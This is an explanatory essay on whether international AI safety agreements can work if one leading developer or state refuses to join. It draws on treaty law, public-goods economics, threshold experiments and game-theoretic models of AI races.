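# Do international AI agreements need every leading developer to accept them?

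## Who would have to accept an AI agreement, and what does acceptance mean?

In an international AI agreement, governments, companies or both accept common rules for developing or using advanced artificial intelligence. Many existing agreements consist of voluntary commitments or broad principles. Researchers who find these too weak have proposed stricter ones, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews. Under these proposals, the training of the most capable models would be inspected, slowed or capped. Only a handful of companies can train such models, most of them in the United States and China, and any of them may refuse to accept an agreement.

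Suppose six companies can train models at or near the current best. Five agree to slow down so that safety research can catch up, and the sixth refuses. The five must decide whether to keep to the agreement while the sixth gains on them, or drop it. If all six work in one country, that country's government can pass a law compelling the sixth to join. If the sixth works under a rival great power, no authority stands above both governments, so the five and their government can only bargain, apply pressure or carry on without it.

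Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed, in principle, a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, calls this "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Any of the companies could in theory slow down alone, but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Competition has driven some of the progress in AI, and the White House does not want to lose the American edge over China.

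### The leading companies and governments

A *leading developer* is a company able to train AI models at or near the current best, or the state with authority over that company. In the United States the companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi, all of which appear in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* How close a company must be to the best is a matter of judgement. The usual measure is the *lead*, the time a trailing developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. Most estimates put the American lead over China at somewhat more than half a year.

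Authority over these companies can overlap. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has its head office in London and its parent company in California. But Washington and Beijing are the two governments that could order most of the leading companies to stop, which is the main reason both appear in every account of an AI agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give two more reasons in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also expect that if the two powers acted together, their influence would probably bring in nearly all other states. This forecast assumes that other governments will come to share the two powers' view of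 the danger.

Some analysts doubt that the United States needs China's agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concede that domestic regulation might be enough for a time if export controls on chips and very strong security around American models preserved the US lead. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down and probably stay ahead. Both arguments work only if China is far enough behind.

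Some refusals matter to an agreement and others may not, so it helps to distinguish holdouts from non-parties. A *holdout* is a leading developer or state that refuses to accept an agreement when the others want it to. A *non-party* is any state that has not joined, whether or not it affects the outcome. China would be a holdout if it declined a limit on training. A country with no AI industry that had not joined would be only a non-party. Some states fall in between. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) imagines an agreement among China and the members of NATO, with some states outside it whose ability to build advanced AI is much lower but not negligible.

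### Treaties, declarations, pledges and laws

Agreements also differ in legal form, which determines whose consent matters. Scholars usually distinguish binding hard law from non-binding soft law. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports a finer scheme that runs from ethical codes and industry self-governance through contracts and technical standards to international agreements and domestic rules with effect abroad. Four forms cover most of what governments and companies have tried or proposed for advanced AI.

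A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that consent to it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted one on AI in 2024. States are the parties, so a company's opinion of a treaty has no legal effect. Once its government has joined the treaty and passed the necessary laws, the company must obey those laws.

A political declaration records what governments intend to do but does not legally bind them. The G20, the group of the world's largest economies, makes such agreements. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants it to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The plan must also accommodate China's ambitions and pressure from technology companies,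 as Enikos reported in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), drawing on the news outlet Politico.

A company pledge needs only the company's signature. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, but the accord uses the term for AI in general, following Trump's preference (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

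The last form, a national law with effect abroad, needs no foreign government's consent. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place their models on the European market, wherever they train them. An American or Chinese company can avoid it by giving up European customers. A large market therefore gives its regulators some power over foreign companies, but none over a government that develops AI only for its own use.

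### Signing, ratifying, complying and staying in

States accept a treaty in stages. A government's signature shows that it approves the text and intends to consider joining. Ratification is the later, formal consent to be bound, and it often depends on people who did not negotiate the treaty. In the United States, for example, two-thirds of the Senate must agree. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it need not yet carry out the obligations. Even a state that ratifies may not be bound immediately, because most treaties have an *entry-into-force clause* specifying which or how many states must ratify before the treaty binds anyone. If the clause names a particular state, that state can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

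Governments and companies can also make a *conditional commitment*, a promise to act that binds only if named others do the same. The first to commit then doesn't have to act alone, but if several parties make such promises, each may wait for the others to act. Anthropic, by contrast, committed to admit outside evaluators whatever its competitors did.

Compliance, which means keeping to the agreement, comes after joining. A company pledge has no ratification stage, but there is a similar gap between signing a pledge and carrying it out. More than two months after signing the White House accord, the six companies were still setting deadlines. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

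The last stage of acceptance is remaining in the agreement. Finke examined a set of arms and environmental treaties and found that most say how a single state may withdraw, but none sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally forbids withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. There is a narrow exception for a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks this would probably apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, so a holdout's progress could give members a lawful reason to leave. But the exception covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who knew that a capable state had refused to join could hardly claim that they did not foresee it catching up. An explicit exit clause would be safer.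 Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a data centre for training leading models, so that members could respond before an outsider overtook them.

An agreement can fail because a leading developer never joins (a failure of participation) or because a member joins and then cheats (a failure of compliance). A developer that never joins has broken no promise, so the members must offer it something, threaten it with something or manage without it. When a member cheats, the others must first find out. Measures against one failure can worsen the other. Intrusive inspections make cheating harder but joining less attractive, and an easy exit attracts members who may later leave.

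### Free riding, leakage and verification

*Free riding* means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. In the case of the six companies, the sixth is somewhat safer because the other five hold back, and it also wins some of their customers. But a company that thinks the danger is imaginary, or that it can build the technology more safely than anyone else, doesn't see itself as a free rider. It sees no benefit in the others' restraint and may refuse even generous terms.

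*Leakage* means that the restricted activity moves to or grows in places outside the agreement. If five companies train fewer models, researchers, investors and chip orders may go to a sixth, which can then grow faster than it would have without the agreement. Restrictions can also slow developers outside the agreement. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies learn a good deal from new American models, so an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy.

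Whether members stay depends on what they expect the rest to do. If one of the five companies left and the other four kept restraining themselves, it would benefit from their restraint while developing at full speed, so leaving looks attractive. If the others would also return to full speed, it would lose that benefit. A *stable agreement* is one that no member gains by leaving, given how the other members would respond. It need not include everyone or achieve much. Two companies far behind the leaders could keep a stable agreement that made no difference to the world.

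Members can respond to cheating only if they learn of it. *Verification* is how they check that others keep to the agreement. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and said its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

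Most proposals for checking that states comply begin with *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Few firms make the chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them, so chips are easier to track than ideas or software. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Showing that the chips are not training a forbidden model is harder, because a cheat could spread the work over many smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the technical methods needed years of research, but that physical access could often replace them if governments wanted an agreement badly enough. They also noted that fewer governments have to join for verification to work when export controls keep the chips in a few countries.

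### What an agreement might require

How much one refusal matters depends on what the members have promised. If five of six companies share accident reports, they can learn from one another even if the sixth shares none. But if the five agree not to build superintelligence and the sixth goes on to build it, their agreement will only have delayed it.

The lightest obligations, including common testing standards, concern information. These require developers to spend money and give up some secrecy, but don't restrict what they can build. Burnham's proposed compact would have developers disclose risks, report incidents, and let independent experts assess how well they manage those risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). It would also keep humans able to intervene in AI systems and direct the technology towards public benefits such as medicine.

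Other obligations would let developers proceed only after meeting certain conditions. The law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. It would also require independent tests, after which a government could block an unsafe model. Evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to that of employees. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, came out the same day as Amodei's and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each threshold only after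 showing adequate safeguards. The proposal suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A training limit is a blunter measure that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders can measure computation more easily than danger. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Crossing the threshold may only bring closer oversight, but some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory, or nobody, could train models.

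The draft by Scher and colleagues is among the strictest. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would forbid new training at a scale a Chinese company has already reached. These limits would not stop progress, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same computation. The draft therefore also restricts research, which is harder to police because it leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that inspectors might use.

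The heaviest obligation is a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American law that would ban it permanently, while Scher and colleagues want to halt its development until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. Nobody can inspect a system that does not yet exist, so their draft enforces the halt through the limits on training and research. A national ban would bind only developers under that nation's authority. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective, because if only the cautious countries stop, the others will continue.

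## When does one refusal undo the restraint of everyone else?

A refusal does much less damage to an exchange of accident reports than to a ban on superintelligence, because the two combine separate efforts into a shared result in different ways. Economists call such a result a *public good*, meaning that nobody can exclude others from it and one party's benefit leaves no less for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and a low risk of world war as examples, and argue that safe AI may be another. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it will probably invest too little.

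### Four ways that efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. If several teams look for a cure for a disease, everyone benefits from the first team to find one, and the other teams' work adds nothing.

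Hirshleifer showed that people come closer to doing what would be best for the group under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and fall further short under the best-shot rule. A landowner who skimps on the wall floods along with everyone else, but a team that stops looking for the cure can hope that another team will find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in the laboratory and found that people behaved much as predicted.

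In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to relations between states. He separates goods that one state or a few can supply from those that depend on the states contributing least and those that depend on everyone's combined effort. Deflecting an asteroid fits the first category, eradicating polio the second and limiting climate change the third. All three examples appear in Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

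In the fourth case, contributions add up but bring no benefit until they reach a threshold, just as a bridge is useless until it is finished. If reaching the threshold takes everyone's full effort, one refusal does as much damage as it would under the weakest-link rule, but otherwise the others can still reach it despite some refusals. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that small countries such as Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for climate policy to depend on them.

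### What kind of effort each AI obligation needs

Each developer that reports incidents or prepares for accidents adds to the shared benefit, so one refusal reduces that benefit but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers invest too little in coordinating their response to failures because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on whoever invests. A refusal does even less damage to common testing standards, because a standard usually becomes more useful to each developer as others adopt it. Once most developers have adopted one, a holdout may have its own reasons to follow.

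Safety research is mostly a best-shot good. If one company discovered a reliable way to control advanced models and published it, the other five could use it without doing any research themselves. A government might fund such work by itself because it would gain even after bearing the entire cost. Blomquist and colleagues, borrowing a term from the economist Mancur Olson, call states in this position a "privileged group". They also point out that methods that make AI safer often make it more capable, so a state may keep them secret to protect its advantage. And a discovery only protects people from the models that developers apply it to. If every dangerous model needs the safeguard, the research may follow the best-shot rule while its adoption follows the weakest-link rule.

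Safeguards against misuse are a weakest-link good. If five companies' models refuse to help build a biological weapon and the sixth company's equally capable model agrees, an attacker will use the sixth. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a single motivated person with AI could accomplish what used to take teams of experts, so one source may be enough. Safeguards fit the weakest-link category only if the sixth model is capable enough to help. A company that rejected the agreement but was several years behind would do less damage.

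A ban on superintelligence also follows the weakest-link rule, because the delay lasts only as long as the least patient capable developer is willing to wait. Suppose the five could build superintelligence in one year and the sixth in three. If the five stop and the sixth carries on at its old speed, superintelligence arrives two years later than it otherwise would, so the sixth's refusal limits what their restraint achieves without making it worthless. If the sixth is only a month behind, the delay is only a month.

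Inspectors who track advanced chips can't say much about who is training which AI systems until they know where nearly all the chips are. They therefore need the cooperation of the few states that make the chips, any one of which could ruin the scheme by selling untracked chips. Refusal by a state that makes and hosts few chips would hardly matter.

Pacing and training limits are the hardest to classify because people expect different dangers from AI. If each of six companies has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11 per cent. If five of them eliminate their risk, it falls to 2 per cent, so their restraint is well worth having without the sixth. But if the danger comes from the first system to pass a certain level of capability, and the sixth company is about to build it, the other five can only delay it, as with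 the ban. If the delay is meant for safety research, it must also be long enough, since three extra months are little use for work that takes a year. Two people who disagree about whether pacing needs China's agreement may therefore have the same view of China but expect different dangers from AI.

Since refusal affects some obligations much more than others, it may help to negotiate them separately. Barrett (2008) recommended this for climate change in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, proposing separate but linked agreements instead of a single treaty. Developers could start exchanging incident reports while still arguing about a ban.

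### The stability test and six developers

Even if an obligation can survive some refusals, the developers that accept it must have a reason to stay. No court can force a great power to keep a treaty, so an agreement between states must be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member keeps to it out of self-interest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how large such an agreement can become, and defines a stable agreement as one that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

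A small example with six identical developers shows how the test works. Each must decide whether to restrain itself. A developer that does so loses 5 but gives everybody, including itself, a benefit of 2, and these benefits add up. A developer that restrains itself alone loses 3 overall, so without an agreement nobody does it. Assume that members of an agreement choose together what is best for them as a group, and that outsiders never restrain themselves.

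| Members restraining | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| 6 | 7 | – | 42 |

One or two members would lose by restraining themselves, so they would not do it. An agreement among three of the six is stable because no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Each member receives benefits of 6 and gives up 5. If one left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider already gets 6 and would get only 3 as the fourth member.

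An agreement among all six developers is not stable. A member that leaves goes from 7 to 10, because the remaining five still get 5 each and keep the agreement going. Agreements of five and four lose members in the same way, until three remain. Each of those three gets 1, while each of the three refusers gets 6. These refusals don't undo the agreement, but they halve the total gain that was possible, and the example doesn't determine which three developers must restrain themselves.

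The six could try to avoid this by promising to end their own restraint if anyone leaves. Leaving would then bring a developer 0 instead of 7, so each would stay. But the remaining five would have to give up 5 each to carry out the threat, and a developer thinking of leaving may doubt that they would. An entry-into-force clause requiring all six to ratify has the same weakness, because the sixth can refuse knowing that the other five can write a new treaty without it.

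In Barrett's model, countries also choose how much to do. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization published a worked example with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Acting separately, each country cuts pollution by 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. When three sign a treaty, each signatory cuts 120 units and gets 4,600, while the seven outsiders still cut 40 each and get 6,200. A fourth country would get only 5,600 by signing, so it stays out. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The three signatories therefore achieve about 12 per cent of the possible improvement.

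Agreements achieve less of the possible gain as the number of countries grows. With sixty developers in the earlier example, a stable agreement would still have three members, and it would achieve only 5 per cent of the possible gain. Barrett's 1994 paper similarly concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. One country's departure does little harm to each remaining member, so the remaining members have little reason to relax their own restraint in response, and the departing country goes almost unpunished.

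Large agreements can be stable, but mainly when there is little to gain from them. In the six-developer example, suppose each developer's restraint gave everybody 0.9 instead of 2. Restraint would then be worthwhile only if all six took part, in which case each would gain 0.4. If one left, the other five would lose by continuing, so they would stop, and the one that left would lose its 0.4. Nobody would therefore leave, but the total gain would be only 2.4, instead of 42. Other versions of the model in the FAO example show the same pattern.

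This result is less severe for AI because there are only a handful of leading developers. An agreement among three of six companies can achieve far more than one among three of 190 countries. But it secures half the gain of a full agreement only if each company's restraint contributes its own share of the benefit, whatever the others do.

### When restraint pays only if everyone takes part

Suppose restraint still takes 5 from each developer, but now gives everyone 12 if all six restrain themselves and nothing otherwise. With all six taking part, each gets 7, as before. If one refuses, the other five would each lose 5 and gain nothing, so they stop, the agreement ends, and everyone gets 0. But a developer that refuses also goes from 7 to 0, so all six have a reason to stay.

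Game theorists call the first version a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each developer does better by refusing no matter what the others do, although all six would be better off if they all showed restraint. The second is a *coordination game*, in which restraint is a developer's best choice if it expects the others to show restraint too. It is stable for all six to join, and also for none to join. Each developer needs to be confident that the others will show restraint, but has no incentive to cheat if they do.

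So a developer with these payoffs would refuse only if it expected another to refuse. One with different payoffs might refuse anyway. Suppose the sixth company thinks the danger is exaggerated and values success at 3, so that joining would leave it 2 worse off. Its refusal would leave the other five worse off by 7 each, or 35 in total, so they could easily compensate it for joining. But because the agreement fails without it, the sixth could demand much more than 2. The others may also not know how much worse off joining would leave it. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied weakest-link goods when each participant knows only its own costs. They found several possible outcomes, and even the best was inefficient.

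In an intermediate case, any four of the six would be enough to secure the benefit of 12. An agreement of four would then be stable. Each member would get 7, and each of the two outsiders would get 12. The agreement would survive two refusals but collapse at the third. Knowing this, each of the six would hope to be one of the two outsiders.

### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

The second version of the example assumes that everyone knows how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, split them into 40 groups of ten, and assigned ten groups to each of four versions of a game.

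Every player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, and another €20 to cover losses. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, whoever had bought it. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15 in a "catastrophe". Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

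An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the others to buy their shares had good reason to do the same, since saving €6 would mean losing €15. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In a second version, players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups succeeded.

In each of the two failures, a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged, which is the closest the experiment comes to a holdout. The other nine had kept their pledges and lost their €15 anyway. They had enough money to make up the shortfall, but the game allowed no second round of buying. AI developers would often be worse off, because if one company trains a forbidden model, its rivals can't cancel the danger by restraining themselves more.

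In the other two versions, players bought their chips without knowing the threshold, which a computerised wheel then set somewhere between 100 and 200. None of the 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. On average they bought fewer than 80 chips, about half as many as the groups that knew the threshold. Four groups bought enough to have some chance of success, at best 20 per cent, but the wheel set the threshold above their totals.

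When the threshold was hidden, a group could make itself safe by buying 200 chips, but each missing chip raised the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Not buying a €1 chip cost a player about €0.20 on average (€0.15 in expected losses and the €0.05 that the chip would have earned), but it cost the group as a whole €2. Every player therefore had a reason to leave the expensive chips to somebody else, which turned the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

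If the threshold lies within a narrower range, each missing chip adds more to the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that cooperation should be possible only when the range is narrower than about 16 chips. They tested five ranges with 500 students, again in groups of ten.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
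| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change comes roughly where the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

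Later experiments had more mixed results. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Wide uncertainty again damaged cooperation. A precise warning halfway through more than doubled the chance of success, though many groups still failed, and a vaguer warning had no effect. Uncertainty may also do less harm when safety costs players less. The same researchers' newer experiment with 750 players, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty reduced contributions when safety required about three-quarters of the players' money, but not when it required about half.

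AI negotiators are in a worse position than the students who faced the widest range. Proposed training thresholds differ widely, and nobody knows at what capability a model becomes dangerous. A treaty can set an exact limit, but developers will fear going slightly over it only if they believe the danger begins there or if the treaty's members penalize them for it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

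The finding about the size of the loss is more encouraging, since developers disagree about how bad an AI disaster would be. But every student knew that the loss would be at least €10, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a developer that expects no disaster at all would act.

### Unequal developers, repeated dealings, leakage and fairness

Real developers differ in size. Suppose safety requires restraint by developers that together hold 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. A company with 30 per cent could block success alone, while one with 5 per cent could not. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about large emitters. If avoiding a climate threshold requires both China and the United States to cut emissions, each has a selfish reason to do so once it is confident that enough others will. An indispensable country can obstruct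 an agreement, but it can't free ride on the efforts of others. Inequality can make it easier to see who will form an agreement, since those with the most to gain have the most reason to begin, but it also makes outcomes harder to predict because more than one set of members may be stable.

Developers also deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs in the first version of the six-developer example recur every year. A member that leaves the full agreement gains 3 in the first year. If the others then stop for good, it loses 7 in every later year, so a member that cares much about the future does better to stay. The threat is again the weak point, because the other five would each give up 5 a year to punish the sixth. Barrett's second 1994 model covers this case. It allows only punishments that the members would not later agree to abandon, and in it, too, agreements achieve little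 when many countries are involved.

Repetition sustains cooperation when players are patient, can see what the others do, and expect to keep dealing with one another. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. That seems too broad for companies that release comparable products every few months. It is more convincing for superintelligence, because a developer that expected one year of cheating to give it a decisive advantage would have little reason to fear retaliation the next year.

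Leakage can turn an agreement that tolerates refusals into one that doesn't. In the earlier example, each developer's restraint gives everybody 2. If customers and researchers moved to any developer that stayed outside, they might reduce the benefit of each member's restraint to 0.8. Five members would then each get 4 in benefits but give up 5, so they would stop. No agreement with an outsider would be worth keeping, while a full agreement would still leave each developer 7 better off. The sixth developer's refusal would therefore end the agreement, even though each member's restraint still adds to the total benefit. Conversely, if an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, as ChinaTalk argues, fewer members would be enough.

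The theory also assumes that everyone is selfish, but the students were not entirely selfish. When the range of possible thresholds was wide, a selfish player should have bought no chips, yet more than a third of the students who knew the size of the loss bought exactly the ten cheap ones. In the first six-developer example, joining always lowers an outsider's payoff by 3, so all six would join if they felt an obligation that outweighed that loss. Resentment has the opposite effect. The three members get 1 each while the refusers get 6, and members who resented this enough might give up their small gain so that the refusers no longer benefited from their restraint.

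Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others on inequality and fairness. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. When the players could choose, the rich still gave much less. Groups that could exchange non-binding pledges avoided catastrophe far more often, because the rich players could signal that they would make up for the poor players' earlier contributions, and the poor were willing to believe them.

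## What do models of an AI race say about a developer that will not slow down?

The theory of public goods mostly leaves out time. Each developer either restrains itself or doesn't, and none is ahead of the others. But a holdout that is level with the leaders can spoil a slowdown at once, while one two years behind can do little to spoil it this year. Economists and philosophers have studied this with mathematical models of AI races, in which developers choose how fast to go or how careful to be, knowing their rivals face the same choice.

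### Cutting corners to win

The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids causing a disaster that would ruin everyone.

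Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The better team is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level above 0.3, its rival could win by taking fewer precautions. It therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If each team valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the rival would be less willing to take risks to win, and the better team could raise its safety level to 0.6. A leader can therefore use its lead to take more precautions, but a reckless runner-up limits how many, even if the runner-up never wins.

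More hostility between the teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams can too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that knowing a lot about a rival's progress also raises the risk, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to skimp on safety.

Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop an AI race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) summarises a later version of the race model by Tan (2025), in which a disaster harms the firm that builds first and the firm that follows equally. The harm therefore doesn't affect a firm's choice between leading and following, and both firms may race even when the venture's expected value to them, counting the risk, is negative.

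### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

The teams in the 2016 model choose a safety level once and cannot react to one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. The two economists wrote it in September 2026, shortly after Amodei called for pacing, to find out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them.

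Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or grows as that firm moves further past the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The less capable firm's position has no effect on the risk.

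Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, with capability measured in years of full-speed progress, a firm's profit rises by about 65 per cent for each year it advances and falls by about 26 per cent for each year its rival advances. If both advance by a year, each earns about 22 per cent more, so both would want to race if there were no danger.

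Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and that *g* is 0.5. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α−β, or 0.2 a year. If both keep pace with safety research, they move at half speed and their profits grow at 0.1. Racing therefore adds (1−*g*)(α−β), or 0.1, to the growth rate, but also exposes them to disaster. This danger may increase as they pull away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value to the firms as the actual, changing danger does. Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1−*g*)(α−β), which in this example is 0.1, or a chance of disaster of a little under 10 per cent a year.

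This comparison is only part of the condition for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. Each firm can choose only its own speed, not joint pacing, and what it gets depends on how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium strategies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1−*g*)(α−β) | Below 0.1 | Racing only |
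| From (1−*g*)(α−β) to (1−*g*)α | 0.1 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1−*g*)α | Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

The middle region exists because a firm loses more by slowing down when its rival doesn't. If both firms give up some progress, each loses α from its own slowdown but gains β from its rival's. If the rival races regardless, the firm loses α and gains nothing. In the paper's example, which uses different numbers, a firm with a small lead would get 0.3396 by slowing down until a rival that always races catches up, and 0.3448 by racing at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the firm race. Two level firms that both slowed down would get 0.40 each.

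The worst case is a holdout that is level with its rival. If it races from the threshold, it becomes the more capable firm and so determines the risk, which is then as high as if both had raced, however much the other firm restrains itself. The holdout also earns at least as much as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does. When the effective hazard is in the lowest region of the table, it would earn more from a joint race than from joint pacing, so the threat of a race cannot deter it.

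### Why the follower may race while the leader waits

In the pacing equilibrium, when one firm is ahead, the follower races at full speed. A leader at the threshold advances only as fast as safety research does, and a leader above it may stop until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up with them, both advance at the speed of safety research.

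In the model, the follower does no harm by racing because only the more capable firm creates risk. The follower also has a reason to hurry, since the leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. A Chinese company that refused to slow down while it was six months behind would therefore be acting as the follower does in the pacing equilibrium. Whether the company would slow down after catching up matters more, because the leader may have no reason to wait if it expects the company to keep racing.

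The leader will also wait only if safety research is close enough behind capability. If it is far behind, the wait would be long, risky and expensive, so the leader races forever, even in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. An agreement that would work while safety is slightly behind capability may therefore stop working if developers delay it too long.

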